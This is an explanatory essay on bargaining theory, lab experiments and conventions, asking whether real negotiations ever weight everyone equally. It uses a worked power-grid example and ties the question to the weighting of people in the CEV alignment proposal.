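# Do real negotiations ever weight everyone equally? Evidence from bargaining theory, experiments, coalitions and treaties

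## The question, and four meanings of equal weight

People face what economists call a *bargaining problem* when they could all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. Two heirs dividing a house face one, as do political parties forming a government and states drafting a climate treaty. Usually some participants have more money, more votes or less need for a deal than others, and one would expect them to get more. Yet some negotiated settlements do seem to count people equally. Anyone who proposes equal treatment as the way to resolve a future conflict needs to know how often this happens and under what conditions.

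One such proposal, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is that a very advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to being the people they wish they were. The AI would act where those improved wishes agree and hold back where they diverge.

Any such scheme, usually called CEV, has to specify whose wishes count and by how much. In the discussion under *Moral Alignment*, a LessWrong forum post about whether AI should serve all sentient beings, one commenter defended "all of humanity equally" as the best available *focal point*, an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Another commenter knew of no bargaining problem that had been solved by weighing everyone in the world equally, and expected "some ad hoc thing that weighs powerful people more". Someone replied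 that one person, one vote is already surprisingly close to how humanity governs itself.

The two sides disagree less directly than they seem to. The sceptic was talking about the outcome of a negotiation between people of unequal power, while the reply was about voting inside existing institutions. The sceptic also didn't separate a claim about the past (no known case) from a forecast. One good counterexample would disprove the claim about the past but only weaken the forecast. "Equally" also has at least four meanings in a negotiation, and a settlement can satisfy one of them perfectly and fail another by a factor of ninety.

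### Three countries and 100 units

Suppose three countries could link their power stations into one grid. Country A has 90 million people, B has 9 million and C has 1 million. The grid would yield benefits worth 100 units a year, which the three countries must divide among themselves. B would supply 70 percent of the generating capacity, A 20 percent and C 10 percent. If the talks fail, each country runs its stations alone. A would get 10 units a year, B would get 30, and C would get nothing because its stations are useless without a connection.

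A party's *fallback*, which theorists call the disagreement point, is what it gets if there is no agreement. The three fallbacks add up to 40, so an agreement produces a *surplus* of 60 units that nobody would otherwise have. No country has a reason to sign a deal that leaves it below its fallback. A *bargaining weight* measures how much a party's interests count in fixing the outcome. One crude measure is the party's share of the surplus. If B received 60 units in total, it would have gained 30 of the 60 surplus units, a weight of one half. An *unrepresented party* is someone whom the agreement affects but who has no seat, vote or veto in making it, such as a town across the border that breathes the smoke from B's power stations.

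There are four ways to treat the three countries "equally". *Per-person equality* counts every affected person the same, whoever represents them, so it divides the 100 units by population. *Per-party equality* counts every negotiating party the same, however many people it represents, so it gives each country a third. *Proportionality to contribution* gives each country a share in proportion to what it brings, here its generating capacity. *Equal gains* gives each country its fallback plus an equal share of the surplus, here a third, or 20 units.

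Dividing a party's share of the outcome by its share of the people affected puts the four rules on one scale. A result of 1 means the party's people get exactly what a headcount would give them, 2 means twice that, and 0.5 means half.

| Rule | Units for A / B / C | Yardstick for A | Yardstick for B | Yardstick for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-person equality | 90 / 9 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Per-party equality | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 33 |
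| Proportionality to contribution | 20 / 70 / 10 | 0.22 | 7.8 | 10 |
| Equal gains | 30 / 50 / 20 | 0.33 | 5.6 | 20 |

Of the four meanings, per-party equality produces the most even figures in the units column but the least even shares per person. It gives a citizen of C 90 times as much as a citizen of A, compared with 60 times under equal gains and 45 times under proportionality to contribution. That order depends on the numbers chosen and would change if C were larger or contributed more.

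Each delegation also benefits most from a rule that it can defend as fair. A does best if people are weighted equally, B if contributions are, and C if countries are. Equal gains is nobody's first choice, but it is the second choice of both B and C. So a negotiator's appeal to equality is weak evidence that they are acting on principle. It would be stronger evidence if their own side stood to lose.

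Per-person equality is the only one of the four rules that B would refuse in this example. It would give B 9 units, and B has 30 without any agreement. The closest a voluntary deal can come to per-person equality is to give B its 30 and divide the remaining 70 between A and C by population, which gives A about 69.2 and C about 0.8. The yardstick is then 0.77 for the people of A and C and 3.3 for the people of B.

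If the grid yielded 400 units instead of 100 and the fallbacks stayed the same, B's nine percent would come to 36, and per-person equality would leave all three countries better off than no deal. That would make per-person equality acceptable but would not make it the likely result, because B could still hold out for more. Equal gains would give it 150.

People have made this argument from growth about AI, which might create so much wealth that nobody need quarrel over shares. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on the CEV proposal, accepts this for people who only want happy, normal lives. But the reader adds that many people also care about the world at large, and those wishes compete for resources, however plentiful they are. In the terms of the example, some parties may want a percentage of the total, and growth can't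 satisfy demands for percentages that add up to more than 100.

Real negotiators may follow none of the four rules. Suppose the three countries haggle and settle on 40 for A, 48 for B and 12 for C. This would be *ad hoc weighting*, in which the negotiators settle the weights for one case without applying a general principle. The gains over the fallbacks are 30, 18 and 12, so weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 describe the settlement exactly. This fit is not evidence of a rule, because some set of weights will describe any division that leaves no country below its fallback. To show that a rule governs a class of negotiations, someone has to state the rule first and then find that it fits settlements that were not used to derive it.

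### Who belongs among the people affected

The yardstick divides by the number of people an agreement affects, which may be far larger than the number represented at the talks. For example, a fourth country, D, might lie downwind of the power stations, with 100 million inhabitants and no seat at the talks, bringing the number of people affected to 200 million. If A, B and C divide the benefits among themselves strictly by population, the deal is equal per person among the signatories, but the yardstick is 2 for each of them and 0 for D.

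The affected population, D, is much harder to bound for a decision about advanced AI than for a power grid, where people can at least argue about it with a map. In Arbital's account, CEV gives equal weight to every living human being, including very young children and uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI and could not vote on anything. Arbital's reasons for including them are that they will be present in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if the project ignored them, and "everyone now alive" is a simple line to draw. Animals and the dead are excluded, partly because they cannot protest or withdraw political support. If the living, on reflection, want to look after animals or honour the wishes of the dead, they can use some of their own influence to do so.

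The line is partly a moral one and partly a matter of who could make trouble. The proposal, which people cite as the model of equal weight for all, counts each person equally only in its main step. It then adds a check to guard against a result that the builders would find horrible. Only contributors to the project take part in this check, weighted by their contribution, and they can accept or reject the result but not amend it.

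The reader's comment that raised the growing pie also lists rival ways to assign weight. Alice wants equal weight for each living person, Bob for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly work out, and Dennis for every human who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in line with current influence. The commenter doubts that any of these is a strong focal point. Carol's proposal changes only how much each person counts. The other four are all egalitarian in some way but differ on who counts, and they would produce very different futures. A figure from the yardstick therefore means little unless we know which population it covers. For treaties and parliaments, that population is normally the living residents, whom governments count, so any agreement that burdens people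 not yet born will look better than it would if they were included.

### Votes, influence and outcomes

Suppose next that the three countries set up a council to run the grid. It decides by simple majority, each country has one vote per million inhabitants, and each casts its votes as a bloc. Every citizen has an equal vote, but A has 90 of the 100 votes and wins every time, so B and C have no influence. If instead each country has a single vote, any two can defeat the third and the countries have equal influence, but a citizen of C has 90 times the voting weight of a citizen of A.

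Votes are fixed by rules that anyone can read in the council's charter. A party has influence if a change in what it wanted would have changed the result. Outcomes are what the parties end up with. Suppose country A dominates the council and country B happens to agree with A about everything. B then gets its way at every meeting without having any influence, and an observer who saw only the decisions would think B was powerful.

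Equal standing can also lead to unequal influence because some people care more than others. Yudkowsky wrote that coherence, the agreement among extrapolated wishes on which the AI would act, is not a simple majority vote. A weak and muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent. Arbital's account of CEV makes a similar point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of an imaginary parliament, in which each delegate has a limited stock of influence and may use much of it on the question that matters most to them. A small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals could then prevent it, provided that most other people did not want it very much. Whether this counts as equal weight depends on whether one compares the delegates' total influence, which is equal, or their influence on a single question, where a minority can prevail.

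There is a nastier case, which Thomas Cederborg pointed out and which a note of 2023 on the Arbital page accepts. In Bostrom's original version of the parliament the fallback is a lottery: if the delegates reach no agreement, each has the same chance of becoming dictator. It is hard to think of a more equal fallback. Now let 1 percent of the population truly prefer to create a hell for everyone else (as a real wish, not a bluff), and let that hell be 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. For the other 99 percent the lottery then offers a 99 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 percent chance of losing 100, which comes to

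0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing. The majority would be better off handing over every resource in return for being left unharmed, and the yardstick for the minority would then be 100. The note treats this case as more than sufficient reason not to start from such a lottery. The case rests on an extreme assumption about how bad one side can make things for the other, but the mechanism is ordinary. A party can extract more when the others fear the fallback more, and giving everyone an equal chance in the fallback does not limit this.

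Researchers can observe some of these quantities much better than others. Bargaining models show what shares would follow if their assumptions held. Laboratory experimenters set the fallbacks and record each share to the cent, but they usually have one person per party, so they cannot distinguish per-person from per-party equality. Cabinet records list the seats each party brought and the ministries it got. For European Union laws, researchers can compare what each government wanted with what the law contained, which measures success directly, but they can only infer influence. Trade and climate agreements record concessions, but outsiders have to estimate what each state would have had without an agreement. Founding agreements fix votes, which anyone can divide by population. In experiments with AI negotiators, researchers can rerun the same negotiation many times, changing only one fallback.

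## How bargaining models turn power into shares

Economists model negotiations in two ways. Some list the properties a settlement should have and work out which settlement has all of them. Others specify who can make which offers and when, then work out what rational players would do. The mathematician John Nash began both approaches, in 1950 and 1953, and most later models either keep his answer or drop one of his assumptions. Headcounts don't affect the outcome in any of these models unless the modeller includes them.

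### Nash's solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can both gain by cooperating. Each knows the other's tastes, and neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Nash measured what an agreement is worth to each person in *utility*, a number derived from that person's choices between gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain 25 units of money and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, 25 units have half the utility of 100. The zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, so we can double all of one person's utilities and still describe the same preferences.

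Nash then looked for a rule that picks one agreement in every bargaining problem and meets four conditions:

- No other possible agreement would make both people better off.
- The choice does not depend on the zero point or unit in which we measure each person's utility.
- If some agreements become impossible but the chosen one stays possible, it remains the choice.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, so that swapping them leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, they gain equally.

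Only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u is a person's utility from the agreement and d is the utility of the fallback. The proof is short. Take the agreement with the largest product and rescale both people's utilities so that each gains exactly 1 from it. No possible agreement can now give a total gain above 2, because a lottery between that agreement and the first one could then yield a product above 1. So all the possibilities fit inside a larger, symmetric set of gains in which no total exceeds 2. In that larger set the first and fourth conditions leave only the point where each gains 1, and by the third condition it is still the choice when we take the extra possibilities away again.

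In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on the scales Nash used, but the two gains can't be compared within the theory because the unit of each scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by ten would raise his gain to 50 without changing the trade.

When both parties value money in proportion to its amount, the rule gives each the same gain over its fallback. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and their fallbacks are 40 and 0. If the first party gets x, the product of their gains is (x − 40) × (100 − x), which is largest at x = 70. The split is 70/30, and each party gains 30. With three parties, the rule maximises the product of three gains. For the countries sharing a power grid, it gives 30/50/20, the same division that equal gains produced earlier.

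Nash wrote that the symmetry condition expresses equality of bargaining skill. It rules out a settlement in which one of two identically placed parties does better by being shrewder or more stubborn, but it does not help a party that arrives with a worse fallback. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) state that, in general, a party that stands to gain little from agreement has the stronger bargaining position.

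A party can also improve its position by making the other side's fallback worse. The 1950 paper left this out by assuming that neither person could harm the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats. Suppose both fallbacks are 0, which would give a 50/50 split, but the first party can inflict a loss of 40 on the second at no cost to itself. If the second party believes the threat, the fallbacks become 0 and −40. The surplus grows to 140 and the solution, which is still symmetric, gives each side a gain of 70, so the first party gets 70 units and the second gets 30. The split would be the same if the first party made no threat but had a fallback of 40.

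In the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor works out a similar case, in which threatening an act that the victim would pay $1,000 to avoid earns the threatener $500. Diffractor worries that such a rule rewards people for inventing nastier and nastier ways to hurt each other, and proposes counting only fallbacks that each side would choose for its own benefit if talks had failed. Diffractor admits that there may be many such fallbacks and no principled way to pick one. A commenter objected that someone free to choose any policy might well choose to carry out threats if talks fail, because that policy would benefit them most.

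Attitudes to risk also affect the shares. If both fallbacks are again 0, the first party's utility might be proportional to the amount it gets, while the second party's is the square root of its amount. The second party is then like the person who found a guaranteed 25 units as good as a coin toss for 100. If x is the first party's share, the product of their utilities is x × √(100 − x), which is largest when x is about 67, leaving about 33 for the cautious party. Poor people are often in this position because the first few units matter far more to them than the last few, so the model gives them less.

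Rausser and Simon (2016) argue in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* that this link between caution and weakness is fragile, though they report that theorists who work from axioms widely accept it. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne found the reverse in a model that follows the bargaining move by move. One person's greater caution could leave the opponent worse off, and a bargainer might want to seem more cautious than he was.

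### Solutions that compare people's gains

Oddly, Nash's third condition can leave a party's share unchanged when the most it could get falls. Suppose two parties with fallbacks of 0 are dividing 100 units, and a new law stops the second party from receiving more than 50. The Nash solution is still 50/50 because that split is still possible, even though 50 is now the most the second party can get. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. With the cap, the first party gets 66.7 and the second gets 33.3, which are two thirds of their maximums of 100 and 50.

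The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ because each meets a condition that the other doesn't. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* considers solutions that are efficient, symmetric and independent of the units of utility. Among these, only Nash's stays the same when unchosen possibilities are removed, and only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is monotonic, meaning roughly that a party never loses when the possibilities improve in its favour.

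Two other solutions sound more like counting everyone equally. The *egalitarian solution*, which Ehud Kalai derived from axioms in 1977, gives all parties the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. The *utilitarian solution* picks the agreement with the greatest total utility. Both require an exchange rate between one person's utility and another's, which Nash's solution does not.

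The division between the risk-neutral party and the cautious one shows how much that exchange rate matters. Suppose the risk-neutral party's utility equals its money, and the cautious party's equals a multiplier times the square root of its money. The table gives the cautious party's share of 100 units for three multipliers.

| Solution | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 10 | Multiplier 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
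| Nash | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 38.2 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Egalitarian | 90.5 | 38.2 | 17.2 |
| Utilitarian | 0.25 | 25 | 100 |

The cautious party would make the same choices in all three columns, so nobody could find the right multiplier by watching them choose between gambles. Raising the multiplier means claiming that the cautious party gets more out of money than the other party does, which is a reason to give them more under the utilitarian solution and less under the egalitarian one.

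At a multiplier of about 11.5, the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions both give the cautious party 33.3, which is the Nash share. This follows from Nash's proof, in which he rescaled utilities until one agreement had both equal gains and the largest total. His solution is therefore always both the egalitarian and the utilitarian choice at one particular exchange rate. That rate depends on the parties' bargaining positions, not on how much either of them enjoys anything. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves the related claim that Nash's solution is a compromise between the two ideals, with more emphasis on the utilitarian one.

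Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a split at the core of bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers with no concrete meaning, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions require them to measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Willingness to pay puts everyone on a common scale, but a rich person will pay more than a poor one for the same relief, so differences in wealth still affect the comparison.

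The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* quotes a textbook's remark that Nash's kind of solution "does not in any way involve interpersonal comparisons of utilities". Nash's solution therefore cannot show that a settlement weighted everyone's welfare equally. Claims of equal weight in real negotiations are usually about things we can compare across people, such as money, votes or ministries.

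*On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) suggests why real parties might follow these rules: societies might settle on the division that costs least to enforce. In one example, two people make a good worth $1, and either can steal it half-finished and sell it for $0.60. A norm deters theft if the penalty is at least $0.60 minus the smaller share. A 70/30 division therefore needs a penalty of $0.30, while an even split needs only $0.10 and is the cheapest to enforce. The cheapest division depends on the method of enforcement. If cheats instead face a fixed chance of losing everything, it is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and under other methods it is Nash's. Tatur assumes in these examples that the two people differ only in their tastes, so the model explains even splits between equals but leaves open what happens when one of them is stronger.

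### Where unequal weights come from

If we drop the symmetry condition, the other three lead to the *asymmetric Nash solution*. It maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the bargaining weights and add up to 1. Anbarci and Sun credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with proposing it in 1972. When both parties value money in proportion to its amount, a party's weight is simply its share of the surplus, as Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, show in a footnote. Power can therefore act through the fallback or through the weight, and the two can pull in opposite directions. With fallbacks of 40 and 0 and weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the first party gets 40 + 15 = 55 units and the second gets 45.

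Under the remaining axioms, how two parties would divide one simple prize determines their weights, and those weights determine how they would divide everything else. We can therefore test the weights against a later negotiation.

Patience is one source of weights. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, had two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. Whoever rejects an offer makes the next one, and the talks may go on for ever, but each round of delay reduces the value of a share. One round later a share is worth only δ₁ times as much to the first player and δ₂ times as much to the second. A proposer need offer the other player no more than the discounted value of refusing and proposing next. If x is what the first player keeps when proposing and y is what the second keeps when proposing, then

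x = 1 − δ₂y and y = 1 − δ₁x, so x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If each round of delay reduces the value of the pie by 10 percent for both players, the player who makes the first offer gets about 53 percent, a small advantage from going first. If delay reduces the value by only 5 percent for the first player and still 10 percent for the second, the first player gets 69 percent. The advantage of going first disappears as the rounds become very short, and the shares then depend only on how fast each player discounts the future. A player with a discount rate of 5 percent a year gets two thirds of the pie against a player with a rate of 10 percent.

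In the asymmetric Nash formula, those two thirds are the patient player's weight. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the results of two versions of the alternating-offers game approach a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. In one version, that pressure comes from the players' impatience, and in the other, from the risk that the talks break down.

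The shares can be very sensitive to the form the pressure takes. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for every round. If the first player's cost is even slightly lower than the second's, the first gets the entire pie. If it is slightly higher, the first gets only as much as the second's cost.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish a fallback from an *outside option*, which a party can take only by leaving the table. Suppose two equally patient players are dividing 100 units in very short rounds, and the first could get 40 by walking out. This option doesn't change the split, because the player already expects 50 and a threat to leave for 40 is not credible. If the outside option were worth 60, the player would get 60, whereas Nash's formula with a fallback of 60 gives 80.

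So a party with 40 may end up with 70 or with 50, depending on how it gets the 40. It ends up with 70 if it receives the 40 while the talks continue, or would be left with the 40 if the talks collapsed by accident. Country B in the power-grid example is in this stronger position because its stations keep producing 30 units a year while the three governments negotiate.

Unequal weights can also represent groups of unequal size, as Kalai (1977) showed in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*. For example, three people with identical interests might negotiate with one person whose interests differ, each with their own seat. If each of the three gains u and the fourth gains v, the ordinary Nash product is u × u × u × v, or u³ × v. Maximizing this product leads to the same agreement as a two-party negotiation with weights of three quarters and one quarter.

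Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same algebra to model one person who is undecided between moral theories. The theories are the bargainers, and each theory's weight is how likely the person thinks it is to be true. Splitting a theory into two identical copies does not change the outcome, because the copies' weights add up to the original weight.

If every citizen of the three countries, with 90, 9 and 1 million people, bargained as an equal, Kalai's result implies that the surplus of 60 units would go 54 to A, 5.4 to B and 0.6 to C. Each country would gain 0.6 units per million people. Adding the fallbacks of 10, 30 and 0 gives totals of 64, 35.4 and 0.6. These differ from the 90/9/1 split of per-person equality because only the surplus is divided by population, after each country has received its fallback. Dividing each country's share of the outcome by its share of the people gives 0.71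 for A, 3.9 for B and 0.6 for C.

A larger total brings the two divisions closer together. If the grid yielded 400 units and the fallbacks stayed the same, population weights would give 334, 62.4 and 3.6 units, and the scores would be 0.93, 1.7 and 0.9. The growth argument from AI is stronger here than when the three countries bargained as countries, but only if something other than growth has already made the weights proportional to population.

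Kalai's reasoning assumes that each of the 100 million people could block the deal, which is not true of any treaty negotiation. Here only the three governments have vetoes, so the symmetric solution gives 30/50/20. Under that solution, a country could even gain by breaking up. If C split into two states, each with a veto, the surplus would be divided into four shares of 15, and C's people would receive 30 units instead of 20. Population weights remove this incentive, but only A's government would want them.

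Unequal weights don't always produce unequal results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a case in which each side's favourite option is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other, while a third option is worth 0.7 to both. The third option maximises the weighted product whenever the weights sum to 1 and neither exceeds 0.7. One party can therefore have more than twice the other's weight without gaining anything from it. When nearly everyone has the same second choice, an equal outcome is poor evidence of equal power.

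Unequal power can also waste some of the gains. The models so far assume that everyone knows what everyone else wants, but Loertscher and Marx drop that assumption. Suppose an owner values an asset at 0.4 and knows only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the owner can name a price and refuse to haggle, the most profitable price is 0.7. A buyer who values the asset at 0.6 then walks away, even though a price of 0.5 would have left both better off. Loertscher and Marx find that when the two sides' possible values overlap like this, bargaining can capture all the available gains only if both sides have equal weights. This is a reason for equal weights that doesn't rely on fairness, but the stronger side still does better with a large share of the smaller total.

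### Majority rule and the power to propose

In the models above, every party can refuse the deal, but in a parliament or council a majority can often impose one. David Baron and John Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) sets out the standard model of such bargaining. A lottery picks one member to propose a division, and the members vote. If a majority accepts, the game ends; otherwise, the lottery picks a proposer again.

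Take three members with equal chances of proposing and no cost of delay. Each can expect a third of the total if the vote fails and the game starts afresh, so a member will accept an offer of one third. The proposer needs one vote besides its own. It therefore offers a third to one partner, keeps two thirds, and leaves the remaining member with nothing. Before the lottery each member has an equal chance of being proposer, partner or loser, so the expected share is

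⅓ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅓ × 0 = ⅓.

Under majority rule, the three members have equal expected shares but always end up with unequal actual ones. If all three had to agree, the proposer would have to give each of the others a third and could keep only a third. In a legislature of 101 members, majority rule lets the proposer keep just over half, while fifty partners get about 1 percent each and the other fifty members get nothing.

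For the power grid, suppose any two countries can divide the surplus but can't reduce the third country's fallback. If C proposes and chooses A as its partner, C takes 40 of the 60 surplus units and A takes 20. The totals are 30 for A, 30 for B and 40 for C, so C gets the largest share of the benefits with 1 percent of the people.

Proposing more often doesn't necessarily help a member either. Suppose one member proposes half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. If the first member could expect more than the others, they would have to offer it a larger share for its vote, so they would leave it out of their coalitions. In equilibrium it gets two thirds when it proposes and nothing otherwise, an average of one third, the same as everyone else.

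These predictions assume that players ignore the history of the talks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein find that assumption hard to justify in their two-player model, because it means a player keeps expecting a 50:50 offer from an opponent who has always demanded 60:40. Researchers have since looked for the proposer's advantage in laboratory experiments and in the records of coalition cabinets.

### People who are not at the table

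In all of these models, only those who can propose, accept or reject a deal affect the result. Suppose again that country D, with 100 million people, lies downwind of the power stations. A filter would cost 10 of the grid's 100 units and prevent 50 units of harm to D. Without the filter, A, B and C share a surplus of 60 and gain 20 each. With it, they would share 50 and gain 16.7 each, so they leave it out. They would still leave it out even if it prevented 5,000 units of harm to D.

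If D has money, it can offer to pay. But A, B and C can go ahead without D, so if the negotiation fails, they get 30, 50 and 20 units and D loses 50. Fitting the filter creates a surplus of 40 units, and splitting it equally gives each of the four countries a gain of 10. D therefore pays 40 units to avoid 50 units of harm. Only 10 of those 40 units pay for the filter, and the other 30 go to the countries that produce the smoke.

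Animals and people not yet born can't even make that offer, so they depend on someone in the negotiation caring about them. Say D cannot pay either, but A's citizens care about the people of D and would give up 12 units for them to have clean air. The filter is now worth more to the three negotiating countries than it costs, so they fit it. The surplus, counting A's satisfaction, is 62 units, and each country gains 20.7. But A receives 12 units of its gain as satisfaction, so it ends up with 18.7 units of money instead of the 30 it would have had without the filter. A has paid 11.3 units for a filter that costs 10, and B and C are each 0.7 units richer than they would have been without it. If A's citizens had been willing to give up only 8 units, the countries would not have fitted the filter.

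## Why self-interested parties sometimes settle on equal shares

Nash's solution gives two parties equal shares of a sum of money if they have the same fallback, bargaining weight and attitude to risk. Parties that differ in these respects can also settle on equal shares, even when each cares only about its own. An equal split may be the one deal that each expects the other to accept, or it may be the local custom. The parties may also agree to equal shares because they have to choose a rule before they know whom it will favour.

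### Equal splits as focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) asked 40 people to each claim part of $100 without talking to a partner, who was doing the same. If the two claims added up to $100 or less, both would get what they claimed. Otherwise, both would get nothing. Claims of $60 and $40 would have worked as well as $50 each, but 36 of the 40 people chose $50 because it was the number they could expect a stranger to choose.

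Schelling argued that negotiators who can talk to each other face a similar difficulty. Both sides would usually accept any of a range of deals rather than have no deal, and each knows this about the other, so each can suspect that the other would take less than it demands. The talks end only when they reach a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. A negotiator who drops from 60 percent to 50 can stop there, but one who drops to 49 has no obvious reason to stop at 49, so the other side waits for more. An equal split is therefore easy to find and hard to reopen, whether or not anyone thinks it fair. Schelling gave the example of splitting the difference over a kidnapper's ransom, which isn't particularly fair.

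His evidence about silent bargaining came from small, informal samples, and he extended it to ordinary negotiations by analogy. He also pointed to real agreements with simple terms, such as the Middle Eastern oil-royalty deals that converged on a 50–50 split a few years after the Second World War.

If the argument is right, people should settle on simple formulas, and equality is only one of those. In another of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax, again without talking. Of the 16 people he asked, 12 divided it $10 and $15, in proportion to income, although the problem is logically the same as dividing a $25 refund, which one might expect people to split evenly. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an even split. A mediator's suggestion could also change the answer. In a problem where one person had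 found $16 belonging to another, a mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and all 15 people asked accepted.

Much of the skill in bargaining lies in deciding which numbers the parties consider when talks begin. Schelling noted that long negotiations often end in equal shares, or in shares proportional to population or national income. The countries funding the United Nations relief agency set up during the Second World War agreed to each contribute 1 percent of their national product, the formula the United States preferred.

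The three countries sharing a power grid have several simple formulas available. B would refuse a division by population, but equal thirds and division by generating capacity would both leave every country better off than no deal. A and C prefer thirds, while B prefers capacity. Each side can hold out for a round number that sounds principled, and we can't use the focal-point argument to predict which side will give way. The claim that "all of humanity equally" is the focal point for CEV has the same problem.

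*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* notes that when the possible agreements have different totals, the one with the largest total may also stand out. If two people can have 50 each, or 90 for one and 60 for the other, the even split is no longer the obvious choice.

### Equal splits as conventions

People who bargain over the same kind of thing year after year can look at what others have done. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is customary, expected and self-enforcing, meaning that each person has good reason to conform as long as everyone else does. His earlier paper *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993) shows how one division of a surplus could become the convention without anyone designing it.

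Suppose there are two large populations, landlords and tenants. In each period, one landlord and one tenant meet to divide 100 units. Each looks at a sample of what the other population demanded in recent meetings, then makes the demand that would gain the most on average if the other side behaved as it did in the sample. If the two demands add up to no more than 100, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Occasionally, someone demands something else by mistake or as an experiment.

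Without those mistakes, almost any division could last forever. If all the tenants on record have asked for 30, landlords will ask for 70, and tenants will then go on asking for 30. Mistakes make some conventions easier to dislodge than others. If a few tenants ask for 31, a landlord who still asks for 70 will get nothing from them, while a landlord who asks for 69 will always get it. The landlord should give way if more than 1 in 70 of the sampled tenants asked for 31. A tenant facing landlords who ask for 71 should give way only if more than 1 in 30 of them did so, because a tenant has less to lose from a failed deal. A 70/30 convention is therefore more likely to move towards equality than away from it. At 50/50, each side gives way only when more than 1 in 50 of the demands it sees are too high. Under any other division, one side gives way sooner, so 50/50 is the hardest to dislodge.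 If mistakes are rare, we should expect to see 50/50 most of the time in the very long run.

That result depends on the two sides being alike. If landlords look at 200 past demands and tenants at only 100, it takes more mistakes to move a landlord. At 50/50, landlords give way after about four mistakes and tenants after about two. At about 67/33, both give way after about three, so the better-informed side ends up with two thirds. In general, the model leads to the asymmetric Nash solution, with bargaining weights that depend on how much information each side has. If the same people were landlords one year and tenants the next, neither side would be better informed or more cautious, so the conditions for 50/50 would be met.

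The model assumes people are rather short-sighted. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, added some people who anticipate how the other side will respond to the record, and the Nash result largely held. The outcome depends more on the kind of mistakes people make. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* finds that the egalitarian solution, which gives everyone the same gain in utility, becomes the long-run norm if people err in their own favour and make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them. If the size of the loss doesn't affect how often people make a mistake, the result is the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

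Crop-sharing contracts in Illinois, under which landowners and tenants divide the harvest, provide some evidence of such conventions. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2001) found that these contracts were much more uniform than differences between farms would justify. Its model of local conformity predicts patches of nearly identical terms with abrupt boundaries between them. Equal percentages would still not give people equal incomes, because half the harvest from fertile land is worth more than half the harvest from poor land. A custom can therefore treat landlord and tenant equally while favouring some tenants over others.

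### How labels and power produce unequal conventions

Even if bargainers eventually settle on equal shares, that may take too long to matter. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates a simpler version of Young's model in which people can demand only 30, 50 or 70 units. Each person remembers the last few opponents' demands and usually makes the best reply to them. If everyone looks the same, 50/50 is the only possible norm, because nobody can tell who is supposed to ask for 70. But the population can get stuck in a state where some people demand 70, others demand 30, and many deals fail. In one such run, the state lasted more than a billion periods, and people averaged about 25 units each, half of what an equal norm would have given them.

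They then gave 50 people a visible light label and 50 a dark one, which made no difference to anyone's abilities. People now remembered how each group had behaved and could treat the two groups differently. Each person had a memory of 20 encounters. From one random starting point, the population reached nearly equal splits within and between the groups. From another, each group divided things equally among its own members, but dark people took 70 and light people took 30 whenever the two groups met. In a third run, members of the light group were also unable to agree among themselves.

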